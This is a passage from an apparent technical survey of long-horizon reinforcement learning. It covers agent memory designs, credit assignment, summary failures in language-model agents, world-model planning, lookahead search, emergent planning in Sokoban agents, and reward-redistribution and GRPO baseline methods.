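where h̃ₜ is a new value computed from the current observation and the previous state, and the gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value it replaces. If the gate stayed at 0.01, each number would fade just as rewards do with γ = 0.99, with almost nothing left after 1,000 steps. The network therefore has to learn to keep the gate almost closed while nothing important happens. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the episode lasts, but everything the agent remembers has to fit into the same list.

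Transformers, the networks behind language models, use attention instead. They store past observations separately, score each one for its relevance to the present step, and take an average weighted by e^score. Suppose an agent has stored 1,000 observations, and the one that shows a key scores 10 points higher than the rest. That observation gets 96% of the weight, whether the agent saw the key 5 steps ago or 999. But an agent that compares every step with all earlier ones makes about 500,000 comparisons in 1,000 steps and about 50 million in 10,000. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this much computation as one reason Transformers have had a more modest effect on reinforcement learning than on other fields.

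Designers can limit how much history an agent has to process by using a window that holds only the most recent steps, but the agent then loses everything older. In an experiment in *Decision Titan* (2026), an agent with a five-step window failed a task that depended on a signal six steps back, while a version with an added long-term memory solved it. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), the agent learns which observations to keep in a small memory.

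An external store holds records outside the network, and the agent retrieves a few when it needs them. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, give the example of a robot that replaces a control board. It has to look at the cable connections before unplugging them, and hundreds of steps later it needs the image of those connections, which is one among thousands. A store can keep the image in full, but the robot still has to find it. If the network reads only a few records, training gives it no direct signal about whether an unread one would have helped.

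Language-model agents usually keep their history as text. When the history is about to exceed the context limit, the harness prompts the model to summarize it and drops the original.

| Memory | Cost | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | Constant per step | Details that later inputs overwrite |
| Attention over a window | Grows with the window | Everything older than the window |
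| External store | Storage and search | Records that the search misses |
| Summary of the context | Extra text generation | Details that the summary omits |

Agents sometimes find a way around a poor memory. In a pilot test by Strauss and colleagues, some agents could see only their last few observations but had to recall a cue from the start of a maze. Some learned to keep turning right and back after seeing one of the cues, so their recent observations revealed which cue they had seen. An agent that could search stored observations learned the task in less than half as many steps.

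### Recalling a key and learning to pick it up

Suppose a corridor of 1,000 steps connects two rooms. In a recall task, a red or blue key hangs out of reach in the first room. The second room has a red door and a blue door, and the agent earns a reward if it opens the one that matches the key. The agent has to remember the colour for 1,000 steps, but credit assignment is easy because the reward comes right after the choice of door.

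In a pickup task, the agent can take a key, which then stays visible in its inventory. A second room has one locked door, and the agent earns a reward if it has the key. The agent doesn't need to remember anything, but it has to learn that taking the key 1,000 steps earlier made the reward possible.

Attention helps directly with recall, because the network can connect the doors with the stored image of the key. It does not directly help the agent learn to pick up the key, because the reward at that point lies in the future and attention covers only the past. The agent still has to learn the value of taking the key through a long chain of TD updates, or from a return whose credit it spreads across 1,000 actions.

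*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) turns this distinction into two measures. The memory length of a task is the number of recent observations needed to predict the next reward and observation as well as the full history would. The credit assignment length is the number of future steps over which the agent must add up rewards before the best action has a higher total than every alternative. The recall task has a memory length of about 1,000 and a credit assignment length of 1, and the pickup task has the reverse.

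Ni and colleagues then built two nearly identical mazes. In both, the agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where one of two branches leads to the goal. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts on a square that shows which branch is correct. In the Active T-Maze, that square is one step to the left of the start, so the agent must first step there to see it. Small penalties for not moving along the corridor make the junction easy to reach, and an agent that never looks can still guess correctly half the time.

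| Task | Agent with an LSTM, a gated recurrent network | Agent with a Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze (memory) | Begins to fail at 250 steps | Succeeds at up to 1,500 steps |
| Active T-Maze (memory and credit assignment) | Fails at 250 steps | Better than the LSTM around 100 steps, fails at 250 |

The Transformer could remember a sign for 250 steps and could reach the junction. Its failure in the Active T-Maze therefore suggests a problem with credit assignment, since the benefit of looking at the sign appears only at the end. Larger Transformers did better at credit assignment lengths of up to about 100, but not at longer ones. Four layers worked no better than two.

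The memory advantage was also smaller in a harder version of the task, which had images and other rewards to collect along the way. In the longest episodes, both kinds of agent chose the right colour only about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Transformers also needed more experience than LSTMs in most tasks that required only a short memory.

### Has later work changed this result?

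Later work mostly supports the distinction, though few experiments test it as cleanly. Wang, He and Jin (2026) found in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* that simple recall hardly requires a trained memory. Their agents saw one of two cues and had to report it after a delay. Some used recurrent networks whose memory units kept their random initial weights, while the layers that processed and read the memory were still trained.

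| Memory unit | Longest delay with 100% success, trained | Same unit, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 128 steps | 128 steps |
| Linear recurrent unit | 512 steps | 256 steps |

This test requires the agent to retain only one bit, but agents with an untrained linear unit also did about as well as those with a trained one across 18 settings of a broader memory benchmark (0.464 against 0.458). Retaining information for a few hundred steps is therefore often the easy part of the task.

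*Memo* (2025) argues that attention makes credit assignment more efficient, because later steps can send learning signals directly to earlier memories. The paper tests this in a maze with a 2,000-step corridor. But the agent sees the clue without having to look for it, so the task mainly measures recall. A direct signal to an earlier memory improves how the network encodes an observation, but the agent doesn't learn from that signal alone that going to look was worthwhile.

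Results on Key-to-Door, a task much like the pickup example, are mixed. Ni and colleagues' agents struggled once 250 steps separated the key and the door. *Stable Hadamard Memory* (2024) reports high success with a different memory design. A better memory can help by letting the value function track whether the agent has the key, which makes the reward easier to predict. But *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) found no consistent difference on its version of the task between a small recurrent summary and a Transformer with the full history.

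Strauss and colleagues still treat the problem as unsolved in October 2026, and they propose to reward an agent for useful observations. In the Active T-Maze, the agent expects 0.5 at the junction without the sign and 1 with it, so the sign is worth 0.5. Their method would raise the learning target for going to look to at least

γᵏb + L,

where b is the value of the information, k is the number of steps until the agent uses it, and L is the return the agent could get while ignoring what it saw. Without discounting, and leaving out the small penalties, this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The agent would no longer have to pass that value back through the whole corridor. Strauss and colleagues proved that the bound is valid when the quantities are exact, but they have not yet tested it with learned estimates, which could be too high.

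### Replacing old information

To switch strategies, an agent often has to replace what it remembers. An agent that has stored "the first group of tools works" needs to stop relying on that when the tools break after the first 15 requests. A memory that only accumulates evidence will hold both the old fact and the new one.

Letting old information fade does not reliably replace it with new information. Suppose a memory adds 1 for each left sign and subtracts 1 for each right sign, and its total shrinks by 10% at every step. The agent should follow the latest sign, and it sees three left signs and then a right sign. If the signs are 10 steps apart, the left signs contribute +0.51 and the total is −0.49, so the agent correctly turns right. If they are 2 steps apart, the left signs contribute +2.00 and the total is +1.00, so it wrongly turns left.

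An LSTM can avoid this because it learns when to erase. It updates its memory cell by

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,

where gₜ is the new content, iₜ controls how much of it to add, and fₜ is the forget gate. If the network sets fₜ to 0 when a new sign appears and to 1 otherwise, only the latest sign remains, however far apart the signs are.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this ability in the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors. Each corridor begins with a new sign that cancels the previous one. The researchers compared an LSTM with three newer designs and an agent without memory:

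- GTrXL is a Transformer adapted for reinforcement learning.
- Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) keeps traces of past inputs that fade at different rates.
- Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores information in a matrix and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken.

The table shows the share of episodes each agent completed, averaged over ten training runs. Corridor length was either fixed at 10 steps or varied randomly between 1 and 10.

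| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 43% | 50% |
| Always 10 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 16% |
| Always 10 | 10 | 83% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 57% | 24% |
| 1 to 10 | 3 | 98% | 0% | 6% | 16% | 0% |
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

FFM provides the clearest evidence that retention is not enough. When corridor lengths varied, it solved all the mazes with one corridor but none with three. It did much better when all corridors had the same length, perhaps because the network could then learn a single way of combining the fading traces, one that always gave the latest sign the most weight.

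Guessing gives 50% with one corridor and 12.5% with three, so GTrXL's scores show that it had not learned to use even a single sign. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether attention can handle outdated information. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that training was unstable because rewards were rare.

The researchers also compared three recurrent networks to see whether gates explain the LSTM's success. The network without gates handled only a few changes in the number or length of corridors, the GRU handled more, and the LSTM handled the most. This supports the explanation, although the networks also differ in other ways.

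In a harder test called Color-Cubes, the agent has to fetch three coloured cubes in turn on a 5-by-5 grid, while cubes it is not looking for may jump to new places. It usually sees where the cubes are but not their colours, so it has to update its memory of some cubes and keep the rest. With three cubes, all five agents scored 0%. This result doesn't show whether memory was the obstacle, but a comparison with an agent that always sees the colours would help to settle that.

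The Endless T-Maze also leaves out part of what makes switching strategies difficult, because every change comes with a new sign. An agent with a broken tool gets no such sign. Even an agent that keeps good records may not switch, like the one that kept an experiment journal but never changed its training strategy.

### When a summary fails

An agent that loses its history may repeat work it has already finished. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a 122-billion-parameter language model during reinforcement learning on terminal tasks, some of which took more than 300 tool calls. In one training campaign, the requested summary length did not match the space available in the context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. Such a mismatch can occur if, for example, a harness requests a 6,000-token summary when only 2,000 tokens are left.

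The harness then fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated completed steps, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts ran out of time. Training still produced rewards, so the fault was easy to overlook. The fault also changed what the model could learn, because the model was now practising working with missing information.

An agent can take more turns even as it improves. In Yang and colleagues' main training run, the average number of turns rose from 10 to 21 while the success rate on a separate test rose from 49% to 64%. A penalty for long attempts would therefore have discouraged useful work as well as repetition, and it would not have restored any lost history. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what the agent still knows after each summary.

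The failed campaign had no matched run with working summaries, so it doesn't show how much good summaries help. Even a summary of the right length can hinder an agent that needs to change course. The agent may retry a failed approach if the summary omits it, and has no reason to question an early guess that the summary states as fact.

### Keeping track of unfinished work

An agent sometimes finds all the information it needs but doesn't finish the job. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated customer service for a shop. An agent might look up an order, agree to an exchange, and end the conversation without entering the exchange in the database.

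The Recuris system adds two memories to a language-model agent. A working memory lists each goal as pending, done or blocked. It marks a goal as done only if the result of a tool call confirms it, so the model's own claim is not enough. A second memory stores skills, which are written instructions for recurring situations, and supplies them when the agent is about to take a relevant action.

In episodes that required a database change, the agent failed to make any change 42% of the time without Recuris and 16% of the time with it. Both versions made about 90% or more of the necessary lookups on both short and long tasks, so the difference was in whether the agent acted on the information it found.

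| Version of the agent | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No added memory | 58.1% |
| Stored skills only | 60.1% |
| All skills shown every turn, for the model to use as it sees fit | 65.6% |
| Working memory only | 82.0% |
| Recuris, with both memories | 83.6% |

The list of verified goals provided nearly all the improvement. Adding skills to it gained only 1.6 points, which could be chance. In a smaller set of airline tasks, success rose from 75.5% to 84.0% with both memories, but the uncertainty was too large to establish an effect.

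Some of what the harness does is not memory in the usual sense, such as reviewing planned database changes and controlling when an episode may end. A rule that stops the agent from leaving early could directly reduce the number of unfinished jobs, and Yu and colleagues did not test the shop agent without that rule. Keeping unfinished work visible did matter, since removing the display of goals and their status lowered the agent's success rate by 17.3 points.

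The working memory was also tailored to the benchmark. A separate agent had revised it after studying failed runs on other tasks of the same kind. In a check on four models, the initial version made no measurable difference. The benefit varied between models. On the shop tasks, Claude Opus 5 improved from 72.4% to 87.9%, while Qwen3.6-35B gained 0.3 points.

### Storing the wrong lessons

An agent can also save lessons from one task for the next, but it has to decide what lesson to draw from each result. In *CHIME*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that success or failure alone is a poor guide, because a good plan can fail due to a mistyped command and a bad one can succeed because the agent repaired it along the way. An agent that stores the wrong lesson will retrieve it in later tasks and repeat the mistake.

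Suppose a good plan works 70% of the time and a bad one 30%. An agent that tries each once will see the bad plan succeed and the good one fail in 9% of cases. If it then records that the bad plan is better and always follows its records, it never tries the good plan again, so it can't discover the error and stays locked in to the bad plan from one task to the next.

CHIME tries to prevent this by asking the model, after each task, whether the result was due to the plan, the execution, both or neither. It keeps separate stores for planning and execution lessons and updates only the one responsible. Each lesson also has a value v between −1 and 1, which changes after every use:

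v ← (nv + δ)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier uses. The feedback δ is positive if the lesson's store gets credit for a success, negative if the model judges the lesson misleading, and zero otherwise. CHIME deletes lessons that still have a low value after several uses.

In tests on four benchmarks with Qwen3.5-Flash, the full CHIME system solved an average of 34.9% of new tasks, compared with 31.7% without stored lessons. When it learned only from outcomes, it solved 32.4%, losing most of that gain. On the customer-service benchmark, CHIME ended with 129 stored lessons, while an earlier method that learns from outcomes ended with 3,585 and solved fewer tasks. Both outcome-based systems tracked on that benchmark peaked in accuracy three-quarters of the way through the training tasks, then got worse as they stored more.

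Some individual results differ from the averages. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the earlier outcome-based method scored higher than CHIME on a function-calling benchmark (70.0% against 67.2%). Removing only the execution lessons from the Qwen system also hurt performance more than removing all lessons, mostly because of one benchmark, so how much each part contributes is uncertain.

CHIME also depends on the model's ability to judge its own work. When Ye and colleagues repeated these judgements, the model gave the same answer 88% to 98% of the time, but consistent answers can still be wrong. In a rerun with the new lesson, 56% to 68% of the failures did not recur, though some would probably have disappeared on a second attempt even without it. A stronger judge raised success rates by 2 to 3 points in single runs.

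Lessons carried over fairly well to a different model on the same benchmark, but less well to other benchmarks. Two tasks can have similar descriptions and still differ in their tools, permitted actions or criteria for success. An agent that retrieves lessons by similarity may therefore apply one where it doesn't hold.

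## Can looking ahead with a model of the environment supply the planning?

An agent can plan by simulating the results of its actions before taking them. This works well over short stretches that the agent can simulate accurately. For longer tasks, the agent also needs a good estimate of what comes after the simulated stretch, or subgoals from another source.

### Planning by simulation

Lookahead requires a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for each action. In chess, the rules of the game can serve as the model, but in most tasks the agent has to learn one. The agent then repeats four steps:

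1. It simulates several sequences of actions from its present state.
2. It scores each sequence.
3. It takes the first action of the best sequence and discards the rest.
4. It observes the result and plans again from there.

The score of a sequence of k actions usually combines the simulated rewards with the estimated value of the last state:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ).

Suppose a Crafter agent looks 5 steps ahead with γ = 0.99. If it collects a sapling, it earns 1 point on the third step and ends in a state worth 2. If it walks toward some iron, it earns nothing yet but ends in a state worth 5. On simulated rewards alone, the sapling scores 0.98 and the iron 0. Adding the discounted value of the final state brings the sapling to 2.88 and the iron to 4.75.

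An agent has to choose which action sequences to simulate because there are too many to try them all. With Crafter's 17 actions, there are about 1.4 million sequences of 5 steps and 2 trillion of 10.

### Tree search in a learned model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that combined selective search with a model it learned. It set a new record on Atari games and played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that MuZero's model predicts only the rewards, values and good policy that the search needs, rather than what the agent will see. The model makes these predictions from a hidden state, a list of numbers it computes from the observation.

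MuZero builds a tree of possible futures, one simulation at a time. In a slightly simplified form, each simulation follows the action with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations of that action, P is the probability the trained policy gives it, N is the number of simulations from that state so far, n is the number that tried this action, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the policy considers likely and the search has rarely tried.

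This rule makes deep search practical but favours familiar strategies. Suppose the familiar action has an average result of 0.5, an untried alternative starts at 0, and c is 1.25. The search first tries the alternative after about 32 simulations if the policy gives it a probability of 10%, and after about 1,800 if the probability is 1%. MuZero partly counters this effect during training by adding random noise to the probabilities at the root of the tree.

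The model may also be least reliable for unfamiliar strategies. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the predictions of MuZero's model became less accurate for policies unlike those that had collected its training data. In most of the environments tested, the gap between the learned model and a perfect one also grew when the search ran without the policy's guidance. An agent that has always farmed may therefore have a poor model of what happens underground, and a search through that model can miss a better strategy or overrate a bad one.

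### How far ahead can a model predict?

A model that predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 50-step forecast right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A forecast can be useful despite errors. If the model puts a distant cow in the wrong place, the agent can still choose the right tunnel. Other errors do more damage than one would expect from the table, because the model predicts each step from its own previous prediction. If it wrongly adds iron to the inventory, every later prediction may include tools the agent could not have made.

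A value estimate lets the agent stop the simulation before too many errors accumulate. If the model is 98% accurate at each step, a 20-step simulation is fully correct about two-thirds of the time, and the value function covers the remaining hundreds or thousands of steps. But the agent has to learn that value function, which is difficult when rewards come late and have to pass back through a long chain of updates. Search can correct mistakes in the values that show up within its 20 steps. If two strategies differ only after that, the choice between them depends on the value estimates.

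### Practising inside a world model

Searching before every action is slow, especially with a large model. An agent can instead practise inside its world model during training and then act without searching. The Dreamer agents work this way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a hand-designed sequence of training tasks. Every Dreamer agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps.

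*Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to Craftax-Classic. After a million steps, the agent earned 69.66% of the maximum reward, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human experts. The comparison figures come from the original Crafter, which is almost the same game.

The agent learned from 96-step stretches of real play and 20-step stretches of imagined play. The imagined stretches were shorter because the world model became less accurate as its simulations got longer. Dedieu and colleagues tested what each part contributed in an earlier version of the paper, where the full agent reached 67.42%.

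| Version of the agent | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Real play, with imagined play added after 200,000 steps | 67.4% |
| Real play only, no world model | 55.5% |
| Imagined play only | 55.0% |
| Real play, with imagined play from the start | 33.5% |

The world model added about 12 points, but only when the agent also practised in the real game and waited until the model was reasonably accurate before practising in it. Practising in a poor model gave worse results than having no model. The table also shows that the agent without a world model did slightly better than DreamerV3, so part of the improvement over DreamerV3 came from a better policy network.

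The comparison with people depends on the measure. Reward is the average success rate over the 22 achievements. Crafter's other standard measure, the score, uses a kind of geometric mean, which penalises an agent for achievements it rarely gets. With only two achievements, success rates of 50% and 50% would score 50%, while 99% and 1% would score about 13%. The agent scored 27.9% and the human experts 50.5%. The agent was evidently very consistent on some achievements but seldom managed others that people could do.

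The method also suits this game particularly well because the world model divides each image into patches that match the game's grid. With larger patches, the reward fell to 45.6%. In the full Craftax game, the agent earned only 5.4% of the maximum. Training took nearly 13 hours with the world model and 15 minutes without it. A world model is therefore most useful where real experience is expensive or dangerous, as in robotics, and less useful in a game that can run a billion steps in an hour.

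### Diamonds from recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. It saw only the screen and controlled the mouse and keyboard. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions, to get a diamond.

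The researchers first trained a world model on the recordings, then trained a policy to imitate the players, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The table compares the policy before and after this last stage, across 1,000 one-hour games.

| Item obtained | Imitation only | After practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
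| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice in the world model helped more with later items than with early ones. It also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful runs from 17 minutes to 13. The agent still rarely obtained diamonds, succeeding in about 7 of every 1,000 games and in only about 1 in 40 of the games where it had an iron pickaxe.

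However, during the test the agent followed a hand-written list of 25 subtasks, from mining ten logs to crafting the iron pickaxe and finally mining for diamonds, so it did not have to work out these steps itself. The result is strong evidence that an agent can improve its skills inside a world model, but much weaker evidence that it can plan a task of 24,000 actions.

The agent's heavy discounting of distant rewards and its short memory help explain why the list was useful. With a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 actions away, or 50 seconds of play, kept only 5% of its weight. The world model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in its simulated inventory sometimes changed for no reason. Hafner and colleagues name long-term memory and automatic subgoal discovery as directions for future work.

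### Replanning and changes of strategy

An agent that replans at every step can change strategy at any step, because it discards the rest of its old plan each time. Suppose it is heading for a bridge and sees that the bridge has collapsed. Its next search starts from a state without a bridge, so the long way round now scores highest.

This works because the change is visible and the model's rules still hold. If the rules change, searching with the outdated model may produce the same bad plan every time. This may be one reason Dreamer never found the shortcut in the maze where lava became safe. Dreamer also does not search before it acts, so it can switch quickly only if its policy already contains the right response.

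A world model can help an agent notice that the rules of its environment have changed, because the agent can compare each prediction with what happens. Suppose the model's predictions are normally right 98% of the time, but only 50% of the time after the rules change. A wrong prediction is then 25 times as likely after a change as before one. If the agent starts with a 0.1% probability that the rules have changed, two wrong predictions in a row raise it to 38% and three raise it to 94%. The agent gets this evidence at every step, even when the task gives no reward until the end. But it has to be designed or trained to use the evidence, and its plans will not improve until it updates the model.

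### Lookahead for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually reason about one action at a time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied cases where the most plausible next action is wrong. Their agents answered questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The database contained a valid route to every answer, and they could inspect possible routes before choosing a link, so uncertainty about the environment could not explain the agents' failures.

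The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link. The single-step agent took the link that looked best at each step. Beam search kept several routes open but ranked them by the same single-step scores. Simple lookahead simulated a few steps before choosing. The researchers' method, FLARE, builds a search tree, usually three steps deep, and has the language model compare whole routes. It uses these judgements to update the values of the earlier choices, takes one step and searches again.

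| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Simple lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The traps were links that scored well immediately but led away from the answer. Beam search chose traps even more often than the single-step agent did, so keeping more options open did not help when the agent ranked those options badly. All the methods did equally well when forced to begin with a correct link, and all failed when forced to begin with a trap, so the first choice was the main cause of the difference between them.

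FLARE raised average accuracy across four language models and two harnesses from 59.8% to 71.8% on the hardest of three question sets, and by about 11 to 12 points on the other two. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time, in five of six comparisons. FLARE needs more computation for each decision, but it beat beam search and simple lookahead at similar token budgets.

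Replanning seems to help too. In ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, an agent that searched and then carried out its whole plan succeeded 73.5% of the time. FLARE, which replanned after each action, succeeded 77.8% of the time, although the two agents may differ in other details of the search.

Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is fundamentally different from planning. They prove that an agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step can do arbitrarily badly, even in a task where looking one step ahead would be enough. Their proof includes cases where the scores contain no information about the future. If the scores were accurate long-term values, picking the highest-scoring action at each step would be optimal. Reinforcement learning aims to learn such values, or the actions they imply. On ALFWorld, a policy trained with reinforcement learning and allowed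 to reason before acting reached 77.4%, practically the same as FLARE.

The models in these experiments are also old by late-2026 standards. Newer reasoning models can compare possible futures in their own chain of thought, and GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and used them to plan. The experiments are good evidence that short-sighted choices cause early, lasting errors, but they don't show that an agent needs a separate search program to avoid those errors.

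### Planning without an explicit model

A model-free agent, which is trained without a world model, might still learn to plan inside its own network. Researchers have studied this most closely in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose its actions because of them. They tested a recurrent network that does three rounds of computation before each move.

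The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the agent's activations. For each square, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. In some puzzles, the agent first formed an obvious route that a wall blocked, then replaced it.

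To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They changed its activations to represent "never step here" on the short route and a first move along the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. The figure was 56% to 81% for routes along which it had to push a box. Random changes of similar size worked in only about 4% to 34% of cases.

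In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. They found groups of activations, which they call path channels, that store the direction in which a box or the player will move from each square. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it, so another can take its place. Preventing the 59 path channels from carrying information between moves cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

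The agent plans without a separate model of the environment, but the weights that extend a path encode where each move leads, which is part of what such a model would contain.

### What would count as proof?

The evidence from a more natural task is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) extended Craftax into ForageWorld, where an agent must find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96-cell map. They trained recurrent agents with PPO and no world model. In each new world, the agents explored in loops around their starting point, then switched to travelling between food patches they had found. They preferred patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more food, and avoided patches with more predators.

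A simple decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its memory. In a post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indication of planning. But an agent that walks a regular loop also has a predictable future position, even if it never compares routes. The agents had also practised reporting their current position, and without that practice the decoder did no better than chance.

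| Evidence | Sokoban agent | Foraging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read future behaviour from the network | Yes | Yes, if the agent also practised reporting its position |
| Plans improve with more time to compute | Yes | Not tested |
| The agent replaces bad plans before acting on them | Yes, in examples | Not tested |
| Changing the internal plan changes the behaviour | Yes | Not tested |

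The last test is the most important, because a network can contain information that it never uses. For the foraging agent, researchers could change the encoded destination from one known food patch to another and see whether the agent goes to the second patch. They could also block its usual path and check whether the encoded route changes before the agent reaches the obstacle. That would show whether the agent can revise a plan, as a change of strategy requires.

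Bush and colleagues give examples of such revision in Sokoban, where the agent formed new routes after walls appeared or disappeared. But Sokoban suits this network unusually well, because each part of the network's memory corresponds to one square of the board and each move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network. It is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

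## How far do better reward signals, graded training and more compute go?

Researchers can also tackle long horizons by giving the agent more informative rewards, starting it on short tasks, or training it for longer. None of these methods requires adding a hierarchy, a special memory or a search procedure. They have produced large gains, but most of the successes rely on extra information about how to reach the goal, such as intermediate rewards, short tasks with checkable answers, or a teacher that can already do the task.

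### Moving a late reward to the step that earned it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced an influential method of this kind in *RUDDER* (2018). It trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's final return from what has happened so far. If gₜ is the prediction after step t, the agent's reward for that step becomes

gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

These differences add up to the last prediction minus the first, so an accurate predictor moves the return to different steps without changing which policy is best.

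In the pickup task, a key opens a door 1,000 steps later. Suppose the agent takes the key in half of its episodes and always opens the door when it has the key. The prediction starts at 0.5, then rises to 1 if the agent takes the key or falls to 0 if it walks past. The agent therefore receives +0.5 or −0.5 immediately and nothing in the corridor, so it no longer has to pass value back through 1,000 steps.

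The predictor still has to learn that the key matters, but it can do so from complete episodes by supervised learning. RUDDER learned much faster than TD methods on artificial tasks with late rewards, and it improved PPO's scores on Atari games, especially those with late rewards. It can't help until the agent has succeeded at least once, and its predictions go out of date as the policy changes.

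Hindsight methods look back from the outcome and ask which actions were unusually common in successful episodes. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and h(a|s) the same probability among episodes that went on to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | s, a) = P(success | s) × h(a|s) / π(a|s).

If the agent takes the key in 20% of all episodes but in 100% of the successful ones, the ratio of the second figure to the first is 5, so taking the key makes success five times as likely as it is on average. A detour that occurs in 30% of all episodes and 30% of successful ones has a ratio of 1 and earns no credit. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues built a learning method on this ratio in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019).

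The ratio is easy to estimate in a game with a few buttons, where the agent repeats each action many times. It is harder to estimate for a language model, which can phrase the same search query in many ways and may never repeat the exact wording.

### One baseline for every turn

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, does not use a value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average return is the baseline. Every action in an attempt gets the same multiplier, which is the attempt's return minus this average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's returns.

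*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why GRPO's gradient estimates become noisier as the number of turns grows. The best simple baseline is close to the expected return from the current state, and any other baseline adds variance proportional to the square of its distance from the best one. GRPO uses the expected return from the start of the task as its baseline at every turn, even though the expected return changes as the task proceeds.

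Suppose an agent answers half of its questions correctly. Its chance of success is 90% after a useful search and 10% after a useless one. The table shows the average of (R − b)², where R is the return and b is the baseline. This average largely determines how noisy the updates for later actions are. The calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| State | Baseline equal to the current chance of success | Group baseline of 0.5 | No baseline |
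|---|---|---|---|
| After a useful search | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| After a useless search | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

After a useless search, using GRPO's group baseline is worse than using no baseline. The group baseline reflects the agent's prospects at the start of a task, and longer tasks give those prospects more time to change. Once the outcome is practically certain, the remaining actions hardly matter, but GRPO still reinforces or discourages them at full strength. Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the group baseline and the agent's actual prospects in a search task could grow considerably as they allowed more turns.

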